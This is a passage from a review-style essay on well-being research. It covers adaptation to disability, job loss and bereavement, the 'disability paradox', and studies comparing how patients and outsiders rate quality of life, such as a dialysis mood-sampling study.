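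Ta divided Britons who became disabled between 2009 and 2018 into three age groups, and only the youngest group showed any adaptation, which was partial and took three years or more. Across everyone she studied, she estimates recovery at between 20% and 80%, but her main sample includes only people whose scores fell in the year they became disabled. This selection exaggerates recovery. Some of these people will have scored low because they were interviewed during a bad week, and their scores would rise by the next interview whether or not they had adapted.

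Youth does not guarantee recovery, however. Poole (2022), in a doctoral thesis on Britons aged 16 to 64, found that severity mattered more than anything else. He measured it by the number of areas of life in which a person has substantial difficulties. Severe disabilities lowered people's scores by about half a point on the 1-to-7 scale in the first year, even when they were short-lived. Ta summarises a 2009 study in which Powdthavee looked at satisfaction with separate parts of life, such as health, housing and social life. Mildly disabled people returned to normal in all of them within three years, but severely disabled people had not done so after four.

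Oswald and Powdthavee looked separately at a small group who most resemble the man in the wheelchair, people with a lasting disability from an accident. Accidents are useful to researchers because they usually happen without years of failing health beforehand. The group's average score fell by nearly two points out of seven, and two years later it had recovered slightly more than half of that. Scaled proportionally to a 0-to-10 scale, a man who began at 7.5 would drop to a little over 4 and climb back to about 6. The man's 7 would then be better than average but still plausible. Oswald and Powdthavee warn that the group was tiny, so the true average could be well above or below these figures.

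Oswald and Powdthavee tested whether satisfaction only appears to recover because the unhappiest disabled people stop answering surveys. They found that neither becoming disabled nor reporting low satisfaction made people significantly more likely to drop out the following year. They also found a recovery on a questionnaire about psychological distress. According to Ta, Lucas also found some recovery on a measure of distress, though none in satisfaction.

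### Losing a job, a husband or a wife

Clark and colleagues applied their method to six events in the lives of Germans between 1984 and 2003, using more than 130,000 yearly answers. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined 188 publications that had followed a total of 65,911 people through eight family and work events, not including disability. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* summarises the combined results for five of these events. Clark's and Luhmann's teams found similar results for the good events and the loss of work, but their results differ for the loss of a partner.

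| Event | Germans, 1984–2003 | 188 publications combined |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Complete adaptation | Gain did not last |
| Birth of a child | Complete adaptation | Gain did not last |
| Divorce | Complete adaptation | Lasting loss |
| Death of a spouse | Complete adaptation | Lasting loss |
| Unemployment | Little adaptation | Lasting loss |
| Being laid off | Complete adaptation | Not in the summary |

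Differences in follow-up time and sample size may explain the disagreement about widowhood. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife*, drawing on Lucas's panel studies, describes a gradual recovery that takes about seven years and may never be complete. Researchers who stopped after three years would record a lasting loss, while Clark and colleagues, whose last category is five years or more, could observe much of the recovery. They also had only 123 widowed men, against 377 women, so they could easily have missed a moderate lasting loss.

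The baseline is again a problem for divorce, because many people are already miserable the year before they separate. According to Ta, Clark and colleagues' approach in effect tests whether people return to where they were just before the event. Someone who was at 7.5 in a good marriage, 6 in its last year and 6 again five years after the divorce would seem to have adapted completely.

Marital status is also a poor guide to whether somebody has a partner. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* reports that 49% of divorced people in the German panel had a partner in 2008. It then groups people by whether they had a partner in 2008, 2012 and 2016, whatever their marital status. Those who had one throughout averaged 7.27, and those who had lost one since 2012 averaged 6.36. Those who had lost one earlier and still had no partner averaged 6.71, almost the same as people who had been without one throughout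 (6.70). This compares different people rather than following the same people over time, but it suggests that the pain of a break-up fades while the lower well-being from having no partner lasts.

The same mistake, in reverse, made marriage seem to have no lasting effect on satisfaction. Lucas and colleagues found in 2003 that Germans were no more satisfied some years after their weddings than before them. But many German couples live together for years before they marry, so the "before" score already included the benefit of a partner. Zimmermann and Easterlin, whose 2006 study the textbook chapter describes, found that single people became more satisfied when they moved in with someone. Their satisfaction rose again around the wedding, then fell back to the level they had reached while living together, which was still higher than when they were single.

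Unemployment is the clearest case of people failing to adapt. In an earlier analysis of three panels, which Clark and colleagues summarise, Clark had found that unemployment "starts off bad and stays bad". People do get over layoffs, even though layoffs often lead to unemployment. A layoff is a single event, and many people who are laid off find another job, so their scores recover because their circumstances improve. Clark and colleagues, by contrast, count someone as unemployed for five years only if the person reports being unemployed at five interviews in a row.

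It is less certain whether unemployment does lasting harm. *Unemployment alters the set-point for life satisfaction*, a 15-year study, found that on average people did not fully return to their earlier level of satisfaction even after finding work again. But according to the textbook chapter, this effect disappeared in later studies with better controls, and any remaining effect probably reflects lower pay.

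The return to work also tests the idea that people adapt because their aspirations fall. In the model S = 7.5 + (C − A), satisfaction depends on the gap between circumstances and aspirations. Suppose a woman's circumstances and aspirations are both 8, so her satisfaction is 7.5. Losing her job lowers her circumstances to 5, and over two years her aspirations fall to 6, which leaves her satisfaction at 6.5. When she finds a job as good as the old one, her circumstances return to 8 and her satisfaction should rise to 9.5, then decline as her aspirations catch up. The textbook chapter reports that panel data show no such temporary rise, so unemployed people seem to keep their old aspirations.

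Oswald and Powdthavee's results for disability also suggest that people did not lower their standards. If they had, those whose disability had ended should have been more satisfied than before it began, but in the fixed-effects model they were about 0.06 points less satisfied. This evidence is weaker than that on unemployment, since lasting harm from the disability could have offset the pleasure of the contrast with it. The result also concerns people who were disabled temporarily, and those who expect never to walk again may revise their hopes more thoroughly.

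The evidence above suggests that people tend to recover from a loss if the bad circumstances end. Someone who is still unemployed or severely disabled tends to stay dissatisfied, while someone with a new job, a new partner or restored health tends to recover. The textbook chapter gives a similar contrast between mothers. Those who had a child with Down syndrome were permanently less satisfied with their lives, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, while those whose baby had a cleft lip and palate, which surgeons can repair, were distressed only for a time. This rule is simpler than the one in *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* (2026), which sorts events by whether a person's own behaviour plays a part in them. That paper cites evidence that people gradually recover from events they did nothing to bring about, but that job loss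 and divorce may shift their usual level of life satisfaction.

Frederick and Loewenstein's definition of adaptation requires circumstances to stay the same, so many of these recoveries do not qualify. Widowhood is the main exception, because the loss is permanent and most widowed people seem to recover much of their satisfaction, even though only 18% of widowed people in the German panel had a partner in 2008.

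### When the score is flat but life has changed

A life-satisfaction score can return to its old level even when a part of life that matters to the person has changed permanently. A 2010 study by Nakazato and Schimmack followed Germans for five years before and after they moved house. Satisfaction with housing fell before the move, jumped afterwards and remained above its starting point, while life satisfaction hardly changed. Someone looking only at life satisfaction would conclude that people get used to a better home and that moving was a waste of money.

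Another explanation, from the textbook chapter, is that people asked about their life as a whole think of what comes to mind, typically family, work and health, but not a comfortable flat. If so, the score shows little about whether the flat was worth having. The disabled men whom Pagán-Rodríguez studied may be a similar case, since their life satisfaction recovered but their satisfaction with their health did not. A less troubling reading is that the men knew their health was worse and had sensibly decided that it wasn't the most important thing in their lives.

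*Subjective Well-Being Across the Lifespan* (2023) also notes that major life events tend to affect people's evaluations of their lives for longer than they affect their emotions. A widow may be laughing at her friends' jokes again years before she would call herself satisfied with her life. During those years, a researcher who measured only her moods would report that she had adapted, even though her life satisfaction had not recovered.

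### How stable scores are over decades

According to set-point theory, a person's satisfaction scores should vary around a level that stays the same for most of their life. Lysberg, Bertelsen and colleagues (2020), in *Change and stability*, used a Norwegian health survey of more than 14,500 people who were in their twenties or thirties in the mid-1980s. Only about 20% of them had a stable level of satisfaction over the following 20 years. Koivumaa-Honkanen, Kaprio and colleagues (2005), in *The stability of life satisfaction in a 15-year follow-up of adult Finns*, sent a short questionnaire to 9,679 healthy adult twins in 1975, 1981 and 1990. The twins' scores were moderately stable, but the first score predicted later ones less well over time.

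These results fit poorly with a strict set-point theory, but they do not refute it. People whose underlying level never changes will still give different answers in good and bad years, so counting people with steady scores understates how many have a steady underlying level. On any theory, scores should also predict later scores less well as the gap between surveys grows, at least at first. Set-point theory predicts that this decline eventually stops. Suppose that scores a year apart correlate at 0.6 and scores ten years apart at 0.4. Over longer gaps, the correlation should level off, perhaps near 0.4, if some part of satisfaction is permanent, and keep falling towards zero if no part is. Three questionnaires in 15 years are too few to distinguish these two patterns.

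A common measure of stability, the standard deviation of a person's scores, has a different weakness, which is that it ignores the order of the scores. *Resilience of self-reported life satisfaction* (Kubiszewski, Zakariyya and colleagues, 2020) uses it to measure instability in 12,643 Australians who had answered in at least eight yearly rounds. A woman who answers 6, 8, 6, 8 and one who answers 8, 8, 6, 6 both have an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. But the first may be fluctuating around a set point of 7, while the second may have been widowed in the third year and never recovered.

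Married couples offer a better test because spouses are not blood relatives. If changes in satisfaction were only random departures from an inborn level, one spouse's changes would not predict the other's. Schimmack and Lucas followed more than 800 German couples for 20 years. The spouses' well-being changed over that time, but they stayed about as similar as they had been at the start, so their well-being tended to move in the same direction. Their satisfaction moved together most closely in areas they shared, such as household income and housing, and less closely in health and leisure.

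Spouses' reported well-being kept rising and falling together for two decades, and in another of Lucas's studies, couples grew less alike after they divorced. People might marry others with a similar disposition, which would make spouses alike from the beginning but would not easily explain either finding.

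## The disability paradox

Panel studies compare disabled people with their own earlier selves, whereas the disability paradox is a difference between the welfare they report and the welfare other people expect them to have. The name comes from *The disability paradox* (1999), by Albrecht and Devlieger, who set out to explain this difference.

### The 1999 interviews

Albrecht and Devlieger held semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people, working from a list of topics but letting people answer at length in their own words. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% reported a good or excellent quality of life.

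Later papers often repeat this percentage, but it is weak evidence about disabled people in general. Albrecht and Devlieger designed the interviews to find an explanation, not to estimate a share of the population. Even if they had picked 153 people at random, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 46% to 62%. Nearly half of those interviewed did not call their quality of life good.

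Albrecht and Devlieger thought that how people rated their lives, whether good or poor, depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with the people and surroundings around them. According to *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease*, a medical article that summarises the interviews, people who gave good ratings tended to mention abilities they had kept, new ways of coping, and being an inspiration to others. People who gave poor ratings often mentioned pain and fatigue.

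Balance is hard to test as an explanation, because one can always describe an unhappy person as having failed to find it. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with ALS (a disease that gradually paralyses the body) who used feeding tubes, also disputes that people weigh good against bad. On this account, people asked about their quality of life report the good things they still experience and treat their impairments as facts of life. Pain and fatigue lower their ratings by getting in the way of good experiences. If that is right, a high rating shows that a person still has things to enjoy, but shows much less about what they have lost.

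The medical ethicist Tom Koch raised a more basic objection in *The illusion of paradox* (2000), a reply in the same journal. According to *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (Hashmi, Keating and colleagues, 2024), he suggested that social support, money, personal outlook or ways of coping could account for the good ratings. Koch set out the argument more fully in *Quality of Life and the Problem with QALY Researchers* (2005). A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a unit health economists use to count years of life, giving less weight to years in poor health.

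Koch argues that the ratings look paradoxical only to someone who assumes that a medical condition predicts how well a life goes. He thinks this assumption is false, because quality of life also depends on education, work, goals, family, income, and things like dropped kerbs and usable buses. He also does not think that people who have never lived with a condition can understand it by imagining it. He compares them to a dating teenager trying to understand a successful twenty-year marriage.

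Koch is right that there is no contradiction, because a false expectation about life with a disability can coexist with a true report of it. But his argument leaves open how good disabled people's lives are. Even if a diagnosis does not predict a poor life, the average disabled person may be less satisfied than the average non-disabled person. Koch also relies largely on memoirs and his own work with hundreds of families, and people who publish memoirs are unlikely to be typical.

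### Three claims under one name

People who cite the disability paradox may mean that most disabled people report good lives, that disabled people report better lives than outsiders expect, or that they report lives as good as everyone else's. Suppose that disabled people rate their lives at 6.5 on average on a 0-to-10 scale, while non-disabled people rate their own at 7.5 and guess that disabled people average 3. Then disabled people report fairly good lives, and far better ones than outsiders expect, but not lives as good as everyone else's.

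Hiller's 2023 review is the most useful test of these claims. Hiller searched two databases for research on disability and well-being, looked through the first thousand results of each search, and checked every issue of the journal *Rehabilitation Psychology* since 2000. He found ten papers since 2000 that compared disabled people in general with non-disabled people, and he also sampled studies of thirteen particular conditions.

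### Do most disabled people report good lives?

In rich Western countries, most disabled people report being satisfied with their lives. In a large 1990 survey that Hiller covers, Mehnert and colleagues found that over two-thirds of disabled people were somewhat or very satisfied. The share fell with severity, from 86% of people with slight disabilities to 80% with moderate, 61% with somewhat severe and 49% with very severe ones. Albrecht and Devlieger's 54.3% falls between the last two figures, so their small sample may have given a roughly accurate result for people with serious disabilities.

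Whether these lives count as good depends on the threshold. Hiller counts an average above the middle of the scale as evidence of a satisfactory life. Britons with four or more years of serious disability barely pass that test, averaging 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. A group with that average contains many dissatisfied people.

The results of a South Korean survey are less cheerful. Most of the disabled adults in it did not report being happy, though few reported being unhappy. *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults* (An, Roh and Kwon, 2025) analyses the government's 2023 survey of people on the official disability register. Interviewers visited them at home and asked "How happy are you now?", on a scale from 0 to 10. Of 7,581 adults, 35.3% answered 7 or more, 50.6% answered 4 to 6, and 14.1% answered 3 or less. The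 man in the wheelchair, with his 7, would be in the happiest group.

The survey included no non-disabled people, so the low scores may partly reflect how Koreans in general answer such questions. About four-fifths of the respondents were 50 or older, which limits what the survey shows about younger people. Among people with severe disabilities, the odds of being happy rather than unhappy were about four times as high for those in paid work as for those without it. Among people with moderate disabilities, those odds were about one-eighth as high for those who always faced discrimination as for those who never did. The survey took place at a single time, so some of these differences may arise because happier people find jobs more easily and notice less discrimination.

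A smaller Korean study, *Factors associated with life satisfaction of Korean older adults with disabilities* (2026), found a similar pattern among 536 disabled older people who lived alone. Those with jobs averaged 35.6 on its satisfaction scale, compared with 22.5 for those without. People with mild disabilities and frequent company were also more satisfied.

*Life Satisfaction Among Individuals with Physical Disabilities in Saudi Arabia* reports that about half of a group of physically disabled adults were dissatisfied with their lives and about 45% were satisfied. But it also cites a study of 453 Saudi teenagers without disabilities, 78% of whom were dissatisfied. The two groups differ in age and probably in many other ways, but the comparison is a reason not to attribute every low score to disability.

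### Do they report better lives than outsiders expect?

The evidence for this claim is strong, and some of the most striking comes from locked-in syndrome, in which damage to the brainstem leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed. Many communicate only by moving their eyes. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed the research and reported that patients' quality of life is better than their carers and relatives tend to assume. Even daily contact with a patient, then, does not remove the misjudgement.

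*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 locked-in patients in which 72% said they were happy and 7% wished for euthanasia. But 58% would not have wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts had stopped. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% said they were happy but would not have wanted to be revived. So people can call themselves happy without thinking that their lives are worth prolonging in all circumstances. The survey reached only patients who could communicate and were willing to answer, and the unhappiest may have been the least likely to respond.

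The scale matters here too. Several studies of locked-in patients use the Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment, including *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) and *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues, 2019). Respondents recall the best and worst periods of their lives and place their present state between them. If a patient's worst period was the first month after a stroke, a positive score may mainly mean that things have improved since then. Relatives judge by a different standard, since they are probably comparing the patient's life with the one before the stroke.

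Hearing a disabled person's account does not always change an outsider's mind. Hoppe (2013), in *Chronic Illness as a Source of Happiness*, describes visiting Sarah, a former doctor with advanced multiple sclerosis who spent most of the day in bed and depended on eight carers. Sarah said she was pleased with her life. Friends dropped in, and in summer she went out in her electric wheelchair to buy ice cream. Hoppe left feeling sorry for her and doubting that she was as happy as she claimed. Hoppe later saw this reaction as the real problem, and argues that talk of a paradox reinforces the idea that happiness and disability are incompatible.

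### Do they report lives as good as everyone else's?

On average, disabled people report lower life satisfaction than non-disabled people. The contrary belief has spread partly through citations that do not support it. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes approvingly quoted the legal scholars Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger, who wrote in 2007 that "a massive body of research" showed little or no permanent loss of enjoyment among people who become disabled. Hiller looked up the three papers in Bagenstos and Schlanger's footnote. One argued against assisted-suicide laws, and another, on spinal cord injury, gave little evidence of complete adaptation. The third, the survey by Mehnert and colleagues, found that disabled people were more than four times as likely as non-disabled people to be dissatisfied with their lives.

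Hiller found that every general study comparing disabled and non-disabled people at a single time reported lower well-being among disabled people. The largest covered 21 European countries and found a gap in all of them. Disabled people came closest to the average in Finland, where their emotional well-being was still about half a standard deviation below it. The researchers counted people as disabled if illness hampered their daily activities, so the gap partly reflects people who were ill when they answered. Such surveys also include people who have only recently become disabled, whose scores may still improve. But the panel studies showed that people with severe disabilities tend to remain less satisfied for years.

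An average across all disabilities hides large differences between conditions. This table gives some of the results that Hiller collected.

| Group | Measure | Compared with people without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with cerebral palsy | Well-being and life satisfaction | No lower |
| Children and adolescents with cerebral palsy | Quality of life | Much lower |
| Adults with spina bifida | Life satisfaction | No difference, in two studies |
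| Children with hearing loss | Quality of life | Lower, mainly in social life |
| Middle-aged people who are blind | Quality of life | Substantially lower |
| People with spinal cord injury | Quality of life | Lower |
| People with rheumatoid arthritis | Health-related quality of life | Lower, with pain and reduced physical function |
| People with traumatic brain injury | Life satisfaction | Much lower |

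Hiller also lists schizophrenia as evidence for equality, because a review of studies from around the world found that patients' quality of life was good overall. That finding supports the claim that many disabled people report good lives, but showing that their lives are as good as other people's would require a comparison with people who do not have schizophrenia.

Whether a disability paradox appears depends as much on the measure as on the condition. Questionnaires on health-related quality of life usually ask about pain, mobility and energy, so people with arthritis score badly on them almost by definition. Hashmi and colleagues used such a measure to check whether the paradox exists, following 3,724 Australians who had reported a disability in 2011. Over ten years, 33% stayed at a high level of health-related quality of life, 36.5% stayed at a low one, and the rest were in between.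 The man in the wheelchair would score lower on this measure because he can't walk, however much he enjoyed his life. Many people in the high group also stopped reporting a disability. Of those who reported one condition in a given year, about a third reported none the next. So the study shows a good deal about disabled people's health over time but little about whether they are satisfied.

### Spinal cord injury

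Researchers have studied spinal cord injury more closely than most disabilities, and their results agree that people with these injuries have lower well-being on average. In a 1985 study by Schulz and Decker, people aged 40 and over with spinal injuries averaged 10.8 out of 18 on a life-satisfaction index. In an earlier general survey, people aged 18 to 64 averaged 13.4 and people over 65 averaged 12.2. Frederick and Loewenstein cited the 1985 study as evidence of adaptation, but Hiller later read the same numbers as evidence of a lasting loss. Hiller also cites a 1997 meta-analysis by Marcel Dijkers, which found that people with spinal injuries consistently had a lower quality of life.

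Weckwerth, Gaschler and colleagues (2025) report in *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic*, citing Richard Lucas's work, that the average person without an injury is more satisfied than about 78% of people with spinal injuries. That corresponds to a gap of just over three-quarters of a standard deviation, the same gap that other researchers calculated from the 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims. The 78% figure is therefore probably that study's result in another form, based on the same 29 accident victims, and not additional evidence.

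Weckwerth and colleagues' data come from much sooner after the injury. They studied 75 patients on ventilators in a German hospital, 46 of them with spinal injuries, who could not speak and answered by looking at pictures on a screen. The patients with spinal injuries felt more trapped and less optimistic than the others. Their overall ratings of their feelings, on a scale from −2 to 2, were not significantly lower (−0.37 against −0.18), but a sample this small could easily miss a real difference of that size. Both groups reported feeling trapped and insecure, which suggests that being on a ventilator in a hospital bed causes much of the distress in the first weeks. Outsiders who imagine that people with spinal injuries are miserable may be roughly right about this period but wrong about the rest of the patient's life.

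### Disability from birth

People born with a disability have not lost an ability they once had, and they choose their friends, work and hobbies while already living with the disability. One would therefore expect them to be more satisfied with their lives than people who become disabled later, and most studies find that they are. Kinney and Coyle (1992), whom Hiller cites, found average life-satisfaction scores of 5.30 for people disabled from birth and 4.97 for people disabled later. The difference was statistically significant but fairly small.

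Bogart (2014), in *The Role of Disability Self-Concept in Adaptation to Congenital or Acquired Disability*, surveyed 226 people with mobility disabilities online and found that those with congenital disabilities were more satisfied with their lives than those with acquired ones. She looked for the reason and found that part of the difference was associated with disability identity (how far people saw being disabled as a positive part of who they were) and with their confidence that they could manage their disability. She surveyed them only once, so it is also possible that satisfied people find it easier to take a positive view of their disability.

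Other, weaker evidence points the same way. *Life Satisfaction and Psychological Capital in Athletes with Physical Disabilities* (2023) found that athletes with innate disabilities rated their lives slightly higher than those with acquired disabilities, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Physical activity and mental health* (2026) cites research that found more depression among people with acquired disabilities. The paper suggests that they feel a greater sense of loss and have absorbed more of society's prejudice about disability before becoming disabled.

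Adults with cerebral palsy or spina bifida appear to be about as satisfied as non-disabled adults. However, the cerebral palsy result comes from a pilot study, and both results exclude people who died young. Hiller cites a study in which half of the people with spina bifida had died by age 28.5, and notes that people with more severe cerebral palsy tend to die earlier. The adults who answer surveys are therefore probably less severely disabled on average than all people born with these conditions. Children with either condition often report a lower quality of life because of pain or poor sleep.

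Acquiring a disability early is not always enough either. In another study in Hiller's review, adults who had injured their spinal cords as children were less satisfied than other adults, and poor sleep seemed to be part of the reason. They had most of their lives to get used to the injury, but it still disturbed their sleep.

### Is disability a "mere difference"?

Philosophers have debated these findings because they bear on whether disability is bad for people. In *The Minority Body*, Barnes argues that physical disability is a "mere difference", which makes a person's body unusual but does not by itself make the person worse off. On the opposing "bad-difference" view, disability would be bad for people even in a society that fully accommodated them. Barnes accepts that disabled people often do worse now, but blames this on ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people and the failure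 to accommodate them.

Barnes argues, in Hiller's reconstruction, that everyone lacks countless abilities. Nobody can fly or remember every book they have read, and people do not usually count these limits as misfortunes. A person who cannot walk lacks one more ability. Barnes also argues that the effect of a disability depends on what it comes with. For a person whose identity centres on running, losing the use of their legs may be a disaster. By contrast, Anna, a woman with multiple sclerosis whom Hoppe interviewed, said that she had always judged herself on her studies, friends and family, and that things would have been very different if she had been a top athlete.

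Hiller replies that people are not so philosophical about their limits. They compare themselves with others, and they find it hard to stop wanting things they have lost. He argues that someone who acquires a disability already has preferences, so it makes little sense to ask how disability would affect a person without any. He would ask how much disability lowers people's well-being, given the preferences they typically have, apart from the effects of society's failure to accommodate them.

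Hiller thinks society explains much of the gap in well-being but probably not all of it. In a 2020 British study, social factors such as work, education and having a partner accounted for 73% of the gap. In a study of young Australians, similar factors accounted for 74% of the gap on one measure of mental health and 54% on another. Hiller points out that not every social factor is ableist. His chronic migraines sometimes keep him from social events, and no social reform could change that. Pain and poor sleep, which lower well-being in several conditions, are also hard to attribute entirely to society.

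These percentages don't show how much of the harm comes from disability itself. If an impairment would keep a person out of work whatever employers did, the loss is still counted as an effect of unemployment, which overstates society's share of the harm. But if strangers stare at a woman in a wheelchair, or she cannot get into her friends' houses, and the survey doesn't cover either, the loss ends up in the unexplained 27% and can be mistaken for an effect of the disability. Since these errors run in opposite directions, society's true share could be higher or lower than 73%.

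The two philosophers also use "by itself" in partly different senses. If it means apart from everything else in a person's life, including their preferences, then low average satisfaction does not refute Barnes, because hardly anything is bad for people in that sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost no philosopher would say that disability as a whole category is bad in that way. If it means apart from ableism alone, Hiller's evidence counts against her. Barnes gives the research much more attention in her later book *Health Problems*. Hiller reports that she remains more sceptical than he is that the studies agree, and that she thinks *The Minority Body* would have benefited from a fuller treatment of them.

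Critics of the mere-difference view also ask why it would be wrong to make someone disabled if disability is not bad for people. Barnes answers that doing so without consent interferes with a person's life, is risky because they may not like the result, and imposes "transition costs" while they learn to live differently. The higher satisfaction of people with congenital disabilities fits this answer, since they never have to make the transition. The panel results for severe disability fit it less well, because a loss of satisfaction that persists many years after people become disabled does not look like a transition cost.

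Other philosophers think that the effects of disability vary too much for either side's verdict to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a complex variation view. Suppose that a disability had a 40% chance of making a person's life worse, a 40% chance of making it better and a 20% chance of making little difference. Calling disability bad, good or neutral would then be misleading, even if the average effect were exactly zero. Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo, who defend a position of this kind, add that nobody can know how a particular disabled person's life would have gone without the disability, since she might have been happy or might have had a serious accident.

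Hiller replies with an analogy to smoking. Two people can smoke the same amount and only one get cancer, and nobody can be sure what would have happened to either if they had not smoked. Researchers could still show that smoking causes cancer by comparing large groups. Hiller argues that studies of thousands of people can likewise show that disability lowers well-being on average, though not for everyone. He calls his position "negatively-averaged disability variantism".

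According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this position is compatible with a complex variation view, because outcomes can vary widely and still be somewhat worse on average. How much the average matters is still disputed. The encyclopedia gives the example of a patient choosing between two life-saving operations. One would slightly restrict the movement of a limb. The other would have no bad effect on 98% of patients but would leave 2% paralysed and in severe pain. The average harm might be the same, yet a cautious patient and a gambler could reasonably choose differently.

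Averages can also hide which good things in life remain available to people with a disability. In *Disability and the Goods of Life*, Campbell, Nyholm and Walter (2021) compared four kinds of disability (sensory, mobility, intellectual and social) with four things that usually make a life go well: happiness, rewarding relationships, knowledge and achievement. They found the disabilities highly compatible with these goods in principle, but attaining the goods can still take more effort or luck. A blind man who loves beauty may find as much of it in music as a sighted man finds in music and paintings together, but he would lose more of it if he lost his hearing.

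The average effect of disability on well-being is a poor guide to decisions about a particular disability. Hiller makes this point against the philosopher Peter Singer, who has argued that parents may sometimes permissibly end the life of a severely disabled newborn, and who used spina bifida as an example of a condition that greatly reduces quality of life. Hiller agrees with Singer about the most severe conditions, such as infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills in early childhood. But he objects that Singer did not check the research on spina bifida, in which adults with the condition are about as satisfied as anyone else. In *How Disability Affects Well-being*, his 2025 summary for the Blog of the APA, Hiller doubts whether it is worth asking how disability as a whole affects well-being, since the answer may differ so much between conditions.

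## Why patients and outsiders disagree, and what patients would give up for a cure

Some of the most pessimistic outsiders work in emergency departments. *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994) compares 153 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three trauma centres with 128 people who had survived injuries high on the spinal cord. Only 18% of the staff imagined they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal injury, whereas 92% of the survivors were glad. Similarly, 17% of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, while 86% of the survivors reported one.

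Such guesses can affect who survives. In the same survey, 28% of the staff thought that a patient's future quality of life should help determine treatment, and 22% would not want anyone to try to save them if they had such an injury. The survivors may have been a fortunate group, since it excluded anyone who had died or refused treatment. But that probably can't explain most of a gap of about 70 percentage points.

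*Surrogate Wars*, an article on disputes about end-of-life care, wrongly attributes the 18% and 92% figures to a 2021 survey of American doctors. That survey, *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* by Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, found that 82.4% of 714 doctors thought people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than non-disabled people. *Surrogate Wars* treats this as proof that doctors fail to see how good disabled people's lives can be, but the evidence is weak because disabled people do report lower satisfaction on average. The survey question does not show whether a doctor who gave that answer was right about the average or badly wrong about the size of the gap. The older survey that produced the 18% and 92% figures is better evidence of a mistake, though it covers only three hospitals.

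In *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public* (1978), Sackett and Torrance asked a random sample of people to value written descriptions of illnesses. The values varied with the label on the illness and with the respondent's own health. According to Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), dialysis patients in that research rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

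Outsiders who expect patients to be unhappy are sometimes right. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, which Gill (1999) helped the campaign group Not Dead Yet to compile, lists nine research findings about disabled people's lives, all of them encouraging. But in *Quality of life of patients with traumatic spinal cord injuries*, Mugisa, Kironde and Mwaka (2023) found that 87.4% of 103 patients at a Ugandan hospital rated their overall quality of life as poor. The patients had lived with their injuries for about 20 months on average, 84.5% had complications and 72.8% had no job.

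Pain is another exception. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that pain patients rated pain as worse than other people did. They had predicted this, reasoning that outsiders underestimate conditions with no clear outward sign.

### Why outsiders get it wrong

One explanation is the *focusing illusion*, the tendency to think about what an injury would change and overlook what it wouldn't. The neighbour of the man in the wheelchair pictures the stairs and the lost Sunday runs, but not the radio, the arguments about politics or dinner with friends, which go on much as before. A separate explanation is that people fail to foresee adaptation. Even a neighbour who remembered the dinners might assume that the misery of the first months would last.

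Failure to foresee adaptation is a better-supported explanation. Riis and colleagues cite two studies of illness that make the focusing illusion look less plausible as the cause. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe an exercise in which people recalled good and bad events from their own past and considered whether their feelings about them had faded faster than they would have predicted. Afterwards, they rated quality of life with paraplegia or a below-knee amputation higher than before.

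The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that outsiders who value an illness are mostly reporting fear. In *QALYs Versus Experience* (2008), he writes that asking a sighted person to compare blindness with perfect health amounts to asking, "Consider being blind. How afraid are you?" He adds that energy matters a great deal when people assess their own well-being, but much less when the public values illnesses. This fits the finding about pain. Outsiders can easily picture using a wheelchair and are frightened by it, but exhaustion and chronic pain, which are hard to picture, may be worse to live with.

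Patients and outsiders may disagree partly because they use rating scales differently, without either group being mistaken. *It must be awful for them*, a study of how people rate health conditions, found that raters' own health affects how they distinguish between milder and more severe conditions. For instance, a healthy person might rate every serious illness near the bottom of the scale, while a patient might see large differences between those illnesses.

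### Sampling the moods of dialysis patients

Riis and colleagues wanted to find out whether healthy people misjudge life on dialysis or patients exaggerate how well they are doing. Patients might act happier than they are around the people who look after them, or remember the good moments of a week and forget the dull ones. To avoid these biases, the researchers sampled people's moods as they went about their lives.

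The researchers recruited 49 people with kidney failure who had been on haemodialysis for an average of 3.3 years. In haemodialysis, a machine filters the blood, usually for about three hours three times a week. Each patient had a healthy control of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, patients and controls carried a handheld computer that beeped at a random moment in each 90-minute stretch of the day (two hours for the first few pairs). After each beep, they rated their mood just before it from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

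At the end of the week, participants estimated how much time they had spent in each mood. They also read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated their moods if that life were theirs. The controls had to imagine having been on dialysis for at least a year. The patients also estimated what their moods would be if they had never had kidney trouble.

| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Controls |
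|---|---|---|
| Sampled during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Same week, from memory | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Typical week, estimated at the end | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined life without kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

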